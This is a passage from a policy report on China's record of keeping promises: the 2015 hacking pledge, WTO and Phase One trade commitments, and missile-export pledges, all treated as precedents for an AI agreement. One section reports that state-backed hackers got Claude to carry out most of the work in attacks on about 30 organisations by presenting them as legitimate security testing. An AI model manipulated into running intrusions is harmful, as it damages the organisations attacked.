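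His company was well placed to measure that trend because its customers included over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Porter concedes that it might have missed stealthier hackers, thefts from companies that bought no outside protection, or thefts from the foreign subsidiaries and partners of American firms. But he considers it almost certain that the earlier volume of theft could not have continued without any vendor or victim noticing. His argument is persuasive about the volume of theft but less reassuring about the value of what was stolen, because one hidden theft of an important design could do more damage than dozens of clumsy break-ins.

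The culprits' identity is also uncertain. FireEye combines clues such as the hackers' tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets. These often point to a country but are weaker evidence of who gave the orders. The Chinese groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. Laura Galante, its director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was hard to know whether intruders worked for the state, or whether their motives were economic rather than political or military.

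Whether an intrusion broke the pledge depended on whether data was stolen and for what purpose. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three groups entered four firms involved in making semiconductors or the chemicals for them. Another gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of the cases it describes from that period. Preparing a theft did not break the wording of the pledge, and navigation software has military uses, so the files may not have been meant for commercial use. FireEye accepted that it often could not classify such espionage without knowing who would use the data.

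Porter, who reads the evidence favourably, writes that the theft of American intellectual property fell to near zero after the agreement. He also mentions a growing collection of business intelligence, "probably to aid Chinese competitors during negotiations", and reconciles the two by noting that nobody had seen the theft of clearly civilian technology. But the pledge protected confidential business information as well as technology. If the Chinese state stole such information by hacking to help a company negotiate, it had broken the pledge by 2017, a year before the NSA publicly accused it.

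Security companies that act as monitors also sell protection against hackers, so they gain from publicising threats and from appearing to see everything. Rival companies can check one another's findings to some extent, but the customer data behind those findings usually stays private. Porter himself thought companies should supply information and let governments decide whether another state had broken its pledge.

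### The accusations of 2017 and 2018

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity company, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. The report of the 2018 US trade investigation accused China of violating the pledge, and the Boyusec case was its only specific example from after 2015. Painter told Mitchell that July that a breach was "not clear" from the report, because people associated with a government may not be acting for it. The State Department would say only that it was monitoring China's adherence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said most people thought the deal was holding.

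Four months later, Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018). He still did not consider the matter clear-cut.

The most detailed accusation came on 20 December 2018, when American prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for hackers who stay in a network for a long time.) The two men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*.

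From about 2014 the group allegedly attacked managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. The hackers installed malicious software disguised as ordinary system files and used it to steal administrators' passwords. With these they could move from the provider's network into its clients' networks, so a single break-in could expose many companies. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives and passed it through other compromised computers before taking it out. The victims, in at least 12 countries, included a global bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a car-parts supplier. The group also stole personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, but the pledge did not forbid spying on military targets.

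American officials differed in how firmly they called this a breach. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the alleged activity violated China's commitment. On the same day, Secretary of State Pompeo and Secretary of Homeland Security Nielsen wrote in *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018) that the United States was "concerned" that it did. British foreign secretary Jeremy Hunt also said that the hacking went against promises China had made to the United Kingdom in 2015 and to the G20 group of large economies, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

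The evidence linking the APT10 hackers to the Chinese state was more explicit than in the Boyusec case, but the evidence of commercial intent was weaker than in 2014. The department's account of the charges names no Chinese company that received the secrets. The charges were for computer intrusion, wire fraud and identity theft, whereas the 2014 indictment had included economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Rosenstein inferred the purpose partly from the victims' industries, many of which appeared in "Made in China 2025", an official plan to promote ten advanced manufacturing sectors. A plan that broad would overlap with many hackers' targets by chance. Still, it is hard to think of a national-security reason to steal from a mining company and a car-parts supplier. If the allegations are accurate, China probably did break the pledge, but the defendants were unlikely ever to face an American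 court that could test those allegations.

### Deceit or a lapsed bargain

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the pledge failed. The first is that Beijing never intended to keep it. Beijing was already moving espionage from the PLA to the more skilful Ministry of State Security, and it presented this reorganisation to Obama as a concession. Hacking fell only while the handover was under way. The second is that Beijing did cut back while relations were good, then resumed after the Trump administration restricted Chinese investment, blocked Chinese telecommunications companies and imposed tariffs. By then, Chinese leaders might have seen little to gain from keeping the pledge.

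The dates give some support to the first explanation. The alleged APT10 campaign began before the pledge and continued into 2018, so at least one group working with the ministry seems never to have stopped. But the published summary does not show when the group stole from each company, so the campaign could have slowed and then picked up again. The timing Joyce gave also only partly matches the trade war. If behaviour worsened over the year to November 2018, the change started before that summer's tariffs, though after relations had begun to sour.

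China's incentives support the second explanation, because b, the yearly benefit of keeping the agreement, had shrunk. In 2015 China gained an undisturbed summit and avoided sanctions. By 2018 the summit was long past, and Washington was punishing China over trade regardless of what its hackers did. Even a government that had signed in good faith would have had less reason to comply. Both explanations may be partly right, since the army may have cut back its hacking while the ministry continued.

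The two explanations have different implications for a new agreement. A government that deceived its partner from the start would deserve a much lower estimate of q, the probability that it will comply next time. A government that complied until the benefits disappeared might keep an AI agreement for as long as it stayed valuable, which would mean protecting the agreement from trade disputes. Either way, China would have broken its promise, because the text had no expiry date and did not make compliance depend on good relations.

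Beijing has accepted neither explanation. Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said that the government had "never participated in or supported anyone in stealing trade secrets" (*China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment*, Macau Daily Times, 2018). She called the APT10 charges fabrications and demanded that Washington withdraw them, the state-run China Daily reported (Zhou, 2018, *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says*). Her denial also covered the period before the pledge, so by China's account there had been no theft to stop. That is hard to reconcile with the details of the 2014 indictment, but it is consistent with Xi's position in 2015 that China opposed such theft and that the United States should raise any concerns privately.

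The American response was mild. Painter had listed formal notice of a violation and sanctions as the available tools. The United States instead brought criminal charges against people it was unlikely to catch, and The China Project's *Trade war, day 168* noted that no sanctions had followed. The threat of sanctions had helped to produce the pledge, but Washington imposed none when it concluded that China had broken it. The National Institute for Public Policy sees this weakness in American enforcement generally.

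### Access to infrastructure and telephone networks

The hacking that has most worried American officials since then has little to do with trade secrets, so the Obama–Xi promise hardly applies to it. More relevant are the voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace that a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on in July 2015. Under one of them, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that, contrary to their obligations under international law, intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Both governments welcomed the experts' report, according to the White House fact sheet.

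In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because the targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Chinese authorities called the story an American invention and attributed the activity to criminals.

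If the American account is right, Volt Typhoon did not break the trade-secret pledge, because it was not stealing for companies. It also did not clearly break the wording of the UN norm, because it had not damaged anything or interrupted a service. But it did threaten the norm's purpose, which is to keep civilian services out of conflicts between states. A rule that forbids only damage offers little reassurance, because no one breaks it until the damage is done. A promise not to use AI against power grids would have the same problem if either side could secretly put the means of attack in place.

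The two governments apparently discussed these intrusions in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked them to American support for Taiwan, in remarks that the American delegation took as an indirect admission and a warning. The report relied on unnamed sources, the remarks were ambiguous, and Beijing has not publicly confirmed the account. If the account is accurate, Chinese officials revealed more in private talks than they had in response to years of public accusations. It would also mean that China saw the access as a deterrent and would be unlikely to trade it for a promise about something else.

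American agencies accuse another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, of breaking into several American telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 they said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that American authorities had requested under court orders. The espionage was on a very large scale, but it resembled the theft of personnel records in 2015, which Washington considered legitimate. Americans had good reason to be alarmed, but the hacking is poor evidence that China breaks its promises, because it broke neither the trade-secret pledge nor, as far as is known, the UN norm.

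### Attacks run by an AI model

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes listed passwords or secrets that turned out to be useless or publicly available.

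Attacks on chemical manufacturers might have broken the Obama–Xi pledge, but that depends on what the hackers took and who received it, and Anthropic established neither. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its attribution.

Like FireEye, Anthropic acted as a private monitor, but it saw the attackers' instructions to the model rather than the traces on victims' networks. Those instructions are better evidence of what hackers are trying to do, but Anthropic could see them only because the hackers chose a model that runs on its own service. If the hackers had run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 on their own computers, its developer would have seen nothing. AI also weakens the kind of measurement that FireEye made. If a few people can direct dozens of attacks, a rise in break-ins need not mean that a government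 has assigned more hackers.

### American hacking and China's accusations

The United States also hacks foreign companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. The New York Times and Der Spiegel used them to report in 2014 that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The NSA wanted to learn whether Huawei had ties to the PLA, and to use the company's equipment to spy on Huawei's customers in other countries. Other documents described surveillance of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

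The disclosures damaged the American case against China just as it was gaining attention. FireEye thinks they quickly sapped the momentum from its own exposure of Unit 61398 a few months earlier. China's state-run Global Times cited them as proof of American hypocrisy. The US government replied that it spied on companies for security reasons and did not pass their secrets to American competitors. The published documents do not show it passing on such secrets, and the hacking they describe came before the pledge, so they are not evidence that the United States broke it. But the distinction between security and commercial spying favored the United States. American companies led in most advanced technologies and had less to gain from stolen designs, so the pledge did not restrict the most valuable American hacking but banned some of the most valuable Chinese hacking.

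China has since made more specific charges. Rappler reported that in December 2018 its Foreign Ministry called it an "open secret" that the United States conducted large-scale network theft against foreign governments, companies and individuals. In 2022 China's computer-virus response centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had also hacked the centre that keeps China's official time, which the country's communications, finance and power systems rely on.

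The evidence for these charges is weaker than Snowden's documents, though not negligible. The report on the university identified hacking tools that matched some in a cache of apparent NSA software leaked in 2016 and 2017. But others could have used those tools after the leak, and the investigators worked for the Chinese state or closely with it. The American accusations against Volt Typhoon also rest partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, although several allied governments and private companies support them.

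Even if China's account is true, hacking a university that works for the military would not break the trade-secret pledge. Access to the timekeeping centre would raise the same problem as Volt Typhoon, because an intruder there could be gathering information or preparing to disrupt the services that depend on it. The UN norm does not forbid either government from holding such access, and neither has offered to give it up.

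## Promises on intellectual property and technology transfer

The Obama–Xi pledge covered only theft by hacking. China has made many other promises about foreign companies' technology in trade agreements, beginning with the terms on which it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. It has mostly kept the promises that anyone can check by reading Chinese law. It is much more doubtful whether it has kept those about what officials say to companies in private.

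### What China accepted in 2001

The WTO administers most of the world's trade rules, and its expert panels hear complaints between members. China's protocol of accession barred national and local authorities from making approval of an investment conditional on transferring technology or doing research in China. In an accompanying report, China confirmed that the terms of any transfer would need only the agreement of the parties to the investment. These commitments rule out forced technology transfer, which means making a foreign firm hand over know-how as a condition of doing business. However, a Chinese company may still ask for technology as a condition of a partnership, and the protocol does not define when a request from a state-owned company stops being commercial.

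China also accepted the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. It requires members to treat foreign owners of patents, copyrights and trademarks no worse than their own citizens, to protect trade secrets, and to impose criminal penalties for deliberate counterfeiting and piracy "on a commercial scale". China rewrote its main intellectual-property laws around the time it joined. TRIPS also requires effective enforcement, but lets each member decide how many police officers and judges to assign to it. A country can therefore have good laws and widespread piracy without clearly breaking the agreement.

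### How companies come to hand over technology

China long required foreign firms in some industries to have a Chinese partner. Until 2022, for example, most foreign carmakers could own no more than half of a passenger-car plant in China. The rule did not require them to share technology, but a carmaker that wanted to sell in China had to negotiate with one of a few eligible partners, often state-owned, which could ask for know-how in return.

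Licensing rules gave Chinese companies a further advantage. Until 2019, a foreign firm that licensed technology to a Chinese one had to accept liability if the technology infringed a third party's rights, and could not claim ownership of improvements the Chinese firm made. Two Chinese firms could negotiate these terms freely. A joint venture could also keep using a foreign partner's technology after the contract expired.

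The most disputed method is unwritten pressure. A factory or a new product needs many official approvals, and an official can ask for more technical detail than the review requires, or hint that an application would go faster if the company shared more with its partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) describes the American complaint as being about a set of policies that together pressured firms to transfer technology or rewarded them for doing so, which would mean that no single rule had to require it.

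Such pressure is hard to prove because it leaves no document except a contract that the foreign company signed. Companies that complain risk being refused their next licence, so most speak only anonymously, and a WTO panel can do little with an anonymous complaint. The main evidence therefore comes from surveys. In 2017 the US-China Business Council found that 19 per cent of responding members had been asked to transfer technology in the past year. A third of those, or about 6 per cent of all respondents, said that the request came from the central government. In a 2019 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 20 per cent of respondents said that they had felt compelled to transfer technology, up from 10 per cent two years earlier. These figures strongly suggest that the practice existed, but they come from firms that chose to answer, and the 2017 survey counted all firms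 that were asked to transfer technology, not only those that were forced to.

The Chinese government said in a 2018 white paper that the transfers were voluntary deals from which foreign companies had profited. Nicholas Lardy, an American economist, pointed out that China was clearly buying a lot of technology, since it paid foreigners nearly $30 billion in licence fees and royalties in 2017. That is a fair reply to the claim that China's progress rests on coercion, but not to the narrower charge that officials made approval depend on a transfer. The 2001 terms forbid that condition even if the company still finds the deal worth accepting.

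China's gains may also have been smaller than is often assumed. Jie Bai and colleagues studied the car industry and found that Chinese carmakers tended to become good at the same things as their foreign partners. But these ownership ties explained only about 8 per cent of the improvement in the quality of Chinese cars between 2001 and 2014. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served several carmakers spread much of the knowledge.

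### Four cases at the WTO

In 2007 the United States brought a case, DS362, against China's enforcement of intellectual property. It complained that Chinese law denied copyright to works banned by the censors, that customs officers could auction counterfeit goods after merely removing the false trademark, and that pirates escaped prosecution if they stayed below certain limits, such as 500 illegal copies. In 2009 the panel upheld the complaints about copyright and trademark removal, where the fault was visible in the legal text. It rejected the complaint about criminal limits because "commercial scale" depends on the product and the market, and the United States had not supplied enough evidence about Chinese markets. China amended its copyright law and customs rules in 2010.

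The United States challenged China's licensing rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2018 (DS542), and the European Union (EU) followed that June (DS549). The EU later added complaints about the approvals needed to make electric cars and develop crop seeds. China removed the main disputed licensing provisions in March 2019, before any ruling. The United States then asked the panel to suspend its work, and the case lapsed. The EU never asked for a panel. Both obtained a change in the written rules, but no panel decided whether China was forcing companies to transfer technology by unwritten means.

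The WTO dispute DS611 shows that an unwritten policy can sometimes be proved. It concerned patents on technology that every phone must use to follow a standard such as 4G. From 2020, Chinese courts ordered some patent owners not to pursue lawsuits in other countries while the courts settled a dispute in China, with fines of up to a million yuan a day for disobeying. The EU complained in 2022 that these orders reflected a policy, which China denied. The panel inferred a policy from five court orders and official statements praising them, but it rejected the EU's main legal claims. Arbitrators reversed that part of the decision in July 2025 and gave China 90 days to comply. There was no law to repeal, so compliance depends on whether the courts issue such orders again.

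The EU could prove this policy because courts write down their decisions, whereas an official who hints at a condition for a licence leaves no such record.

### Rulings obeyed and rules evaded

Scholars who study China's response to WTO rulings judge it more favourably than American officials do. In 2018 James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, examined 22 completed disputes. They found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one, which the complainant had not pursued. Timothy Webster called his 2014 study *Paper Compliance* because China generally amended the measures that rulings condemned but did not always open the markets they affected. Weihuan Zhou's 2019 book similarly concludes that China usually does what a ruling strictly requires and little more.

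Bank cards are the standard example of the gap between China's trade commitments and its practice. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against Chinese rules that protected China UnionPay, the state-backed card network. China was supposed to comply by 2013, but it did not let a foreign network clear payments in renminbi until 2020, when it licensed an American Express joint venture.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates and enforces American trade agreements, gives a far harsher verdict in its annual reports. In one, it accused China of "violating, disregarding and evading WTO rules", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. But in the same report, it blamed most of the harm China does to other WTO members on China's state-led economy, and much less on breaches of existing rules. In a statement published by USTR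 (2025), Katherine Tai, then the trade representative, introduced the 2024 report by complaining that China was still state-directed after 23 years of membership.

The latest edition, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), still lists technology transfer and trade secrets among its concerns. In October 2026, a senior American trade official again accused Beijing of trying to dominate whole industries globally while keeping a non-market system, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

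The scholars and USTR are mostly measuring different things. The scholars ask whether China complies after losing a case. Governments tend to bring cases they can document, so China's good record on rulings is weak evidence about practices that never reach a panel. USTR asks whether China has become the market economy that Washington expected in 2001. That standard is much vaguer, and USTR's disappointment is poor evidence that China breaks specific promises.

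### The American investigation and China's new law

In August 2017 USTR opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it retaliate against foreign practices it finds unfair. In March 2018 it concluded that China forced companies to transfer technology, discriminated against foreign licensors, used state money to buy American technology firms and stole trade secrets by hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service, some experts thought most of these practices were too widespread for the WTO to address case by case, and WTO rules covered some of the practices unclearly or not at all. USTR's findings carry less weight than a WTO ruling would, because USTR investigated the case, judged it and enforced the outcome itself.

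The United States eventually put tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of yearly imports from China, which retaliated against $110 billion of American trade. In March 2019, during this dispute, China adopted a Foreign Investment Law, which took effect in January 2020. Article 22 forbids officials to use administrative means to force technology transfer, and another article provides for punishing those who do. China also changed its law on administrative licences to the same effect.

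For the first time, China's main law on foreign investment plainly prohibited officials from using "administrative means" to force technology transfer, a practice that Chinese diplomats denied. This was real progress on paper, and the timing suggests that American pressure helped to produce it. But enforcement still depends on a company's willingness to accuse an official whose approval it may need again. The ban also may not cover a state-owned partner that insists on technology in a negotiation, since the partner is not obviously using administrative means. The lifting of ownership limits in the car industry probably did more for carmakers, because a company that needs no partner can refuse to share its technology.

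### The Phase One deal

The United States and China signed the Phase One trade agreement on 15 January 2020. It went further than the Foreign Investment Law by prohibiting both formal and informal pressure to transfer technology, including making a transfer a condition of a licence or any other advantage. Transfers had to be voluntary and on market terms. China also promised not to support purchases of foreign companies aimed at acquiring technology prioritised in its industrial plans.

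The intellectual-property chapter was more precise. It counted hacking and disclosure by officials as ways of misappropriating a trade secret, and it made misappropriation easier for owners to prove in court. For example, if an owner showed that a rival had had access to a secret and was using materially the same information, the rival had to prove that it had not misappropriated the secret. An outsider can find that rule in a Chinese statute and see from published judgments whether courts apply it, but those judgments will not record an official informally pressing a company to transfer technology.

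Other promises were specific but small. The Congressional Research Service notes that China agreed to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, but not to approve them. China could therefore comply fully without opening the market.

The Phase One deal gave neither government a way to obtain an impartial finding about who had broken it. Officials had 90 days to settle a complaint, after which the complaining side could take "proportionate" action of its own choosing. If the other side thought the action was in bad faith, its remedy was to withdraw from the deal. This process was faster than the WTO's, and it suited Washington, which wanted to be free to restore tariffs.

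Jamieson Greer, who took part in the negotiations and is now the trade representative, said in May 2026 that an earlier draft of the deal China signed had covered industrial subsidies and other parts of China's economic system. The draft went "all the way to the top in China" and came back with those parts struck out, according to *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices* (Li, 2026). China would have had little reason to bargain so hard over the text if it had intended to ignore the whole agreement, so it apparently expected some of its promises to bind it, at least enough to cause trouble later.

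### Two hundred billion dollars of extra purchases

The easiest Phase One promise to check was China's commitment to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The increase was to consist of $77.7 billion in manufactured goods, $52.4 billion in energy, $37.9 billion in services and $32 billion in farm products.

In the best-known count, Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that China bought about 58 per cent of what it had promised, including 83 per cent of the farm products and 37 per cent of the energy. The Congressional Research Service puts the overall share at about 57 per cent, and 60 per cent for goods alone. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives a commitment of more than $535 billion and a shortfall of more than $217 billion, so China bought about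 59 per cent. The shortfall was larger than the $200 billion of extra purchases it had promised, so China would have bought more by repeating its 2017 purchases.

A government that meant to keep its promise might also have missed the target. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing and stopped most Chinese tourists and many students from spending money in the United States, and Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded. Even a government trying to comply was therefore likely to fail, so by Bayes' rule the failure should lower trust in China much less than such a large shortfall otherwise would. But the Congressional Research Service also blames Chinese efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, which were partly the government's choice. China had signed a target it would have struggled to meet even in good years, perhaps because signing alone brought relief from further tariffs.

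China's commerce ministry says the country met its commitments on intellectual property and market opening on time and "fully" delivered on expanding trade, according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*. The claim about expanding trade is not credible as a description of China's purchases. The ministry's claim that American export controls and investment restrictions hindered trade while the deal was in force is more credible. The ministry also accuses Washington of breaking the agreement's spirit, and American officials make the same kind of charge against China.

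### An investigation without a verdict

In October 2025 USTR opened a new Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept the Phase One deal. In its notice, USTR says China appears to have broken its commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services as well as purchases. It gives figures only for the purchases and asks the public for "concrete examples" of the rest. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that takes a hard line on Chinese trade, submitted a response. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Section 301 China’s Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025) alleges that China still forces foreign investors to transfer technology.

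The notice refers to five years of engagement with China but does not mention the deal's own 90-day procedure. *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China’s Implementation of Phase One*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that American law has a separate provision for a country that fails to carry out a settlement of an earlier Section 301 case.

The investigation began days before Trump met Xi in South Korea. Trump suggested he might drop it in exchange for a trade agreement, according to a press report quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe of China's Compliance with Phase I Deal*. Greer kept it open despite the two leaders' truce, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Tariff Probe to Stay Despite Trump-Xi Deal, Greer Says* (2025). In February 2026, China threatened "all necessary measures" if the investigation led to tariffs, The Straits Times'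 *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs* reported. USTR held its hearing in December 2025 but appears to have announced no decision by early December 2026. By law, it generally has 18 months to decide when a trade agreement is at issue, which would give it until April 2027.

USTR's Special 301 report reviews each year how other countries protect intellectual property. In 2025 USTR found that China had failed to carry out, or had only partly carried out, a number of its Phase One commitments on intellectual property. USTR kept China on the Priority Watch List in April 2026 because of continuing concerns over technology transfer, trade secrets and counterfeiting, according to China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). But USTR (2026) gave its worst rating, Priority Foreign Country, to Vietnam.

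China's compliance with the newer truce has also been mixed. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on other farm products (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). On 6 November, Bessent and Greer again warned China about possible shortfalls (Moroses, *Bessent, Greer Warn China Over Trade Truce Commitments*, 2026).

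### What Washington did with its own promises

China's strongest reply is that the United States broke WTO rules to punish China for unfairness. In 2000 the WTO adopted a ruling that let Section 301 stand because Washington had undertaken not to use it to declare WTO violations without going through the WTO. In 2018 the US Trade Representative called most of the Chinese practices "unreasonable" rather than WTO violations, which arguably respected the wording of that undertaking. But the tariffs exceeded the limits the United States had accepted as a WTO member, and they applied only to China. A WTO panel ruled against them in September 2020. The United States had argued that the tariffs protected public morals against theft and coercion, but the panel found that it had not adequately explained how taxing the chosen products would do so.

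The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. The body had lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges since 2017. An appeal now leaves a ruling unresolved, so the tariffs stayed. Washington had real grievances against the judges, who in its view had invented obligations and made it too hard to act against subsidies from state-owned companies. But most other members wanted to reform the body and keep it running, and the blockade also let the United States avoid obeying rulings it disliked.

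China has also blocked a WTO ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. It did so in 2023, after a panel ruled against its retaliation for American steel and aluminium tariffs. But China, unlike the United States, has joined the EU and others in a substitute appeals system, and it lost DS611 under that system.

A panel ruled for China again in January 2026, this time against American tax credits for clean energy. USTR (2026) replied that the rules were inadequate to deal with China's excess production. That may be right, but the United States is still bound by the rules it signed. China now publishes its own reports on American compliance, and in the 2025 edition it demanded an end to Trump's "reciprocal tariffs", according to China Daily.

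American tariffs have also given China less reason to comply. After Phase One, the United States halved the duty on the latest batch of goods to 7.5 per cent and suspended another planned increase, but kept 25 per cent duties on the earlier batches, worth about $250 billion a year. In October 2026 it continued the oldest of these duties, on some $50 billion of goods (McLoone, 2026, *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension*).

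On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed further tariffs on Chinese goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, of up to 20 per cent, or 40 per cent if talks fail, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains that they would largely replace emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. China's tariff commission had already said that it would adjust its countermeasures if Washington did this, according to Global Times' *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. As with the 2015 hacking pledge, China has less reason to comply if it will be punished either way.

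### Which promises China kept best

| Kind of promise | What outsiders can check | China's record |
|---|---|---|
| Change a named law or regulation | The published text | Mostly kept, sometimes late |
| Let foreign firms own more of a business | Rules and company registers | Kept in cars; slow or partial in bank cards |
| Buy a set value of goods and services | Trade statistics | Just under 60 per cent in 2020–21 |
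| Never press companies to transfer technology | Mostly anonymous testimony | Disputed, probably broken often |
| Run a more market-based economy | No agreed measure | Not kept, by American accounts |

Specific promises were kept better than general ones overall, but precision was not enough, since China missed its purchase target by a wide margin even though everyone could measure it. The best-kept promises required a single act within the central government's power, such as deleting a clause from a regulation. The purchases also depended on markets and a pandemic, and the ban on pressuring companies to transfer technology depended on the restraint of thousands of officials and state-owned companies, year after year.

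Greer says that Washington has "mostly" given up on changing China's system and now prefers "managed trade", which in practice means more promises that can be measured. For AI, a promise to publish safety rules for developers would resemble the legal changes that China usually made. A numerical limit on training compute would be more like the purchase commitments, if outsiders had statistics as good as those on soybeans. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would leave each government to judge the other's compliance for itself, as both have done with technology transfer since 2001.

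## Arms-control promises and crisis hotlines

Promises about missiles and nuclear weapons are closer precedents for an AI agreement than trade deals, because they affect how well a state could fight. China broke several pledges on missile exports before it stopped the most serious transfers. The United States has more often left agreements openly than violated them in secret. The two countries' military hotlines have failed in several crises when they were most needed.

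### China's missile-export pledges

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres, and of their parts. China was not a member and had commercial reasons to sell. In 1979 its government, short of money for modernisation, had told ministries to start selling surpluses, according to a US estimate described in Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*.

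In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese parts for Pakistan's M-11 short-range missiles. China then promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Washington lifted the sanctions after China confirmed the promise in writing in February 1992. By the end of that year the State Department was investigating reports that China had delivered 24 complete M-11s to Pakistan, according to *Suspected Chinese missile sale overshadows US trade visit*, an article in Arms Control Today. Washington had meanwhile agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft, which Beijing considered a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. The Taiwan deal may explain why China put so little value on its new pledge.

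In 1993 the US government concluded that China had again supplied M-11 parts, though not whole missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A finding that China had supplied whole missiles would have required much harsher sanctions, so Washington had a reason to be cautious. The transfers broke Chinese pledges and American law but did not violate a treaty, because the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is not one.

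In a joint statement of October 1994, China agreed not to export any ground-to-ground missile "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States again lifted sanctions. The two countries chose this wording to try to close a loophole. The M-11 flew slightly less than 300 kilometres with its usual payload, so China could claim that it fell outside the limit, even though it could fly further with a lighter one.

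In November 2000 China made a broader promise that covered missile components and technology. In exchange, Washington resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets and dropped sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, as Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. Less than ten months later, Washington sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile technology to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). The two governments disagreed over whether the pledge covered contracts signed before November 2000. In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service still judged that China had failed to fulfil the pledge, in *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2002).

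In all three bargains, China received most of its reward for making the promise. Washington could restore sanctions later, but only after detecting a new transfer and accepting another dispute with Beijing. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by releasing benefits in stages as each side complied.

China eventually tightened its export rules. In August 2002 it published regulations and a control list for missile exports, as it had promised in 2000. The MTCR's members rejected China's application to join in 2004 because they doubted its enforcement of these controls. A general export-control law took effect in December 2020. By American accounts, the Chinese government itself has stopped nuclear-related proliferation and transfers of complete missile systems. But the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that Chinese entities, mostly companies and traders, have continued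 to supply foreign weapons programmes, and that Washington still considers China's export controls weak.

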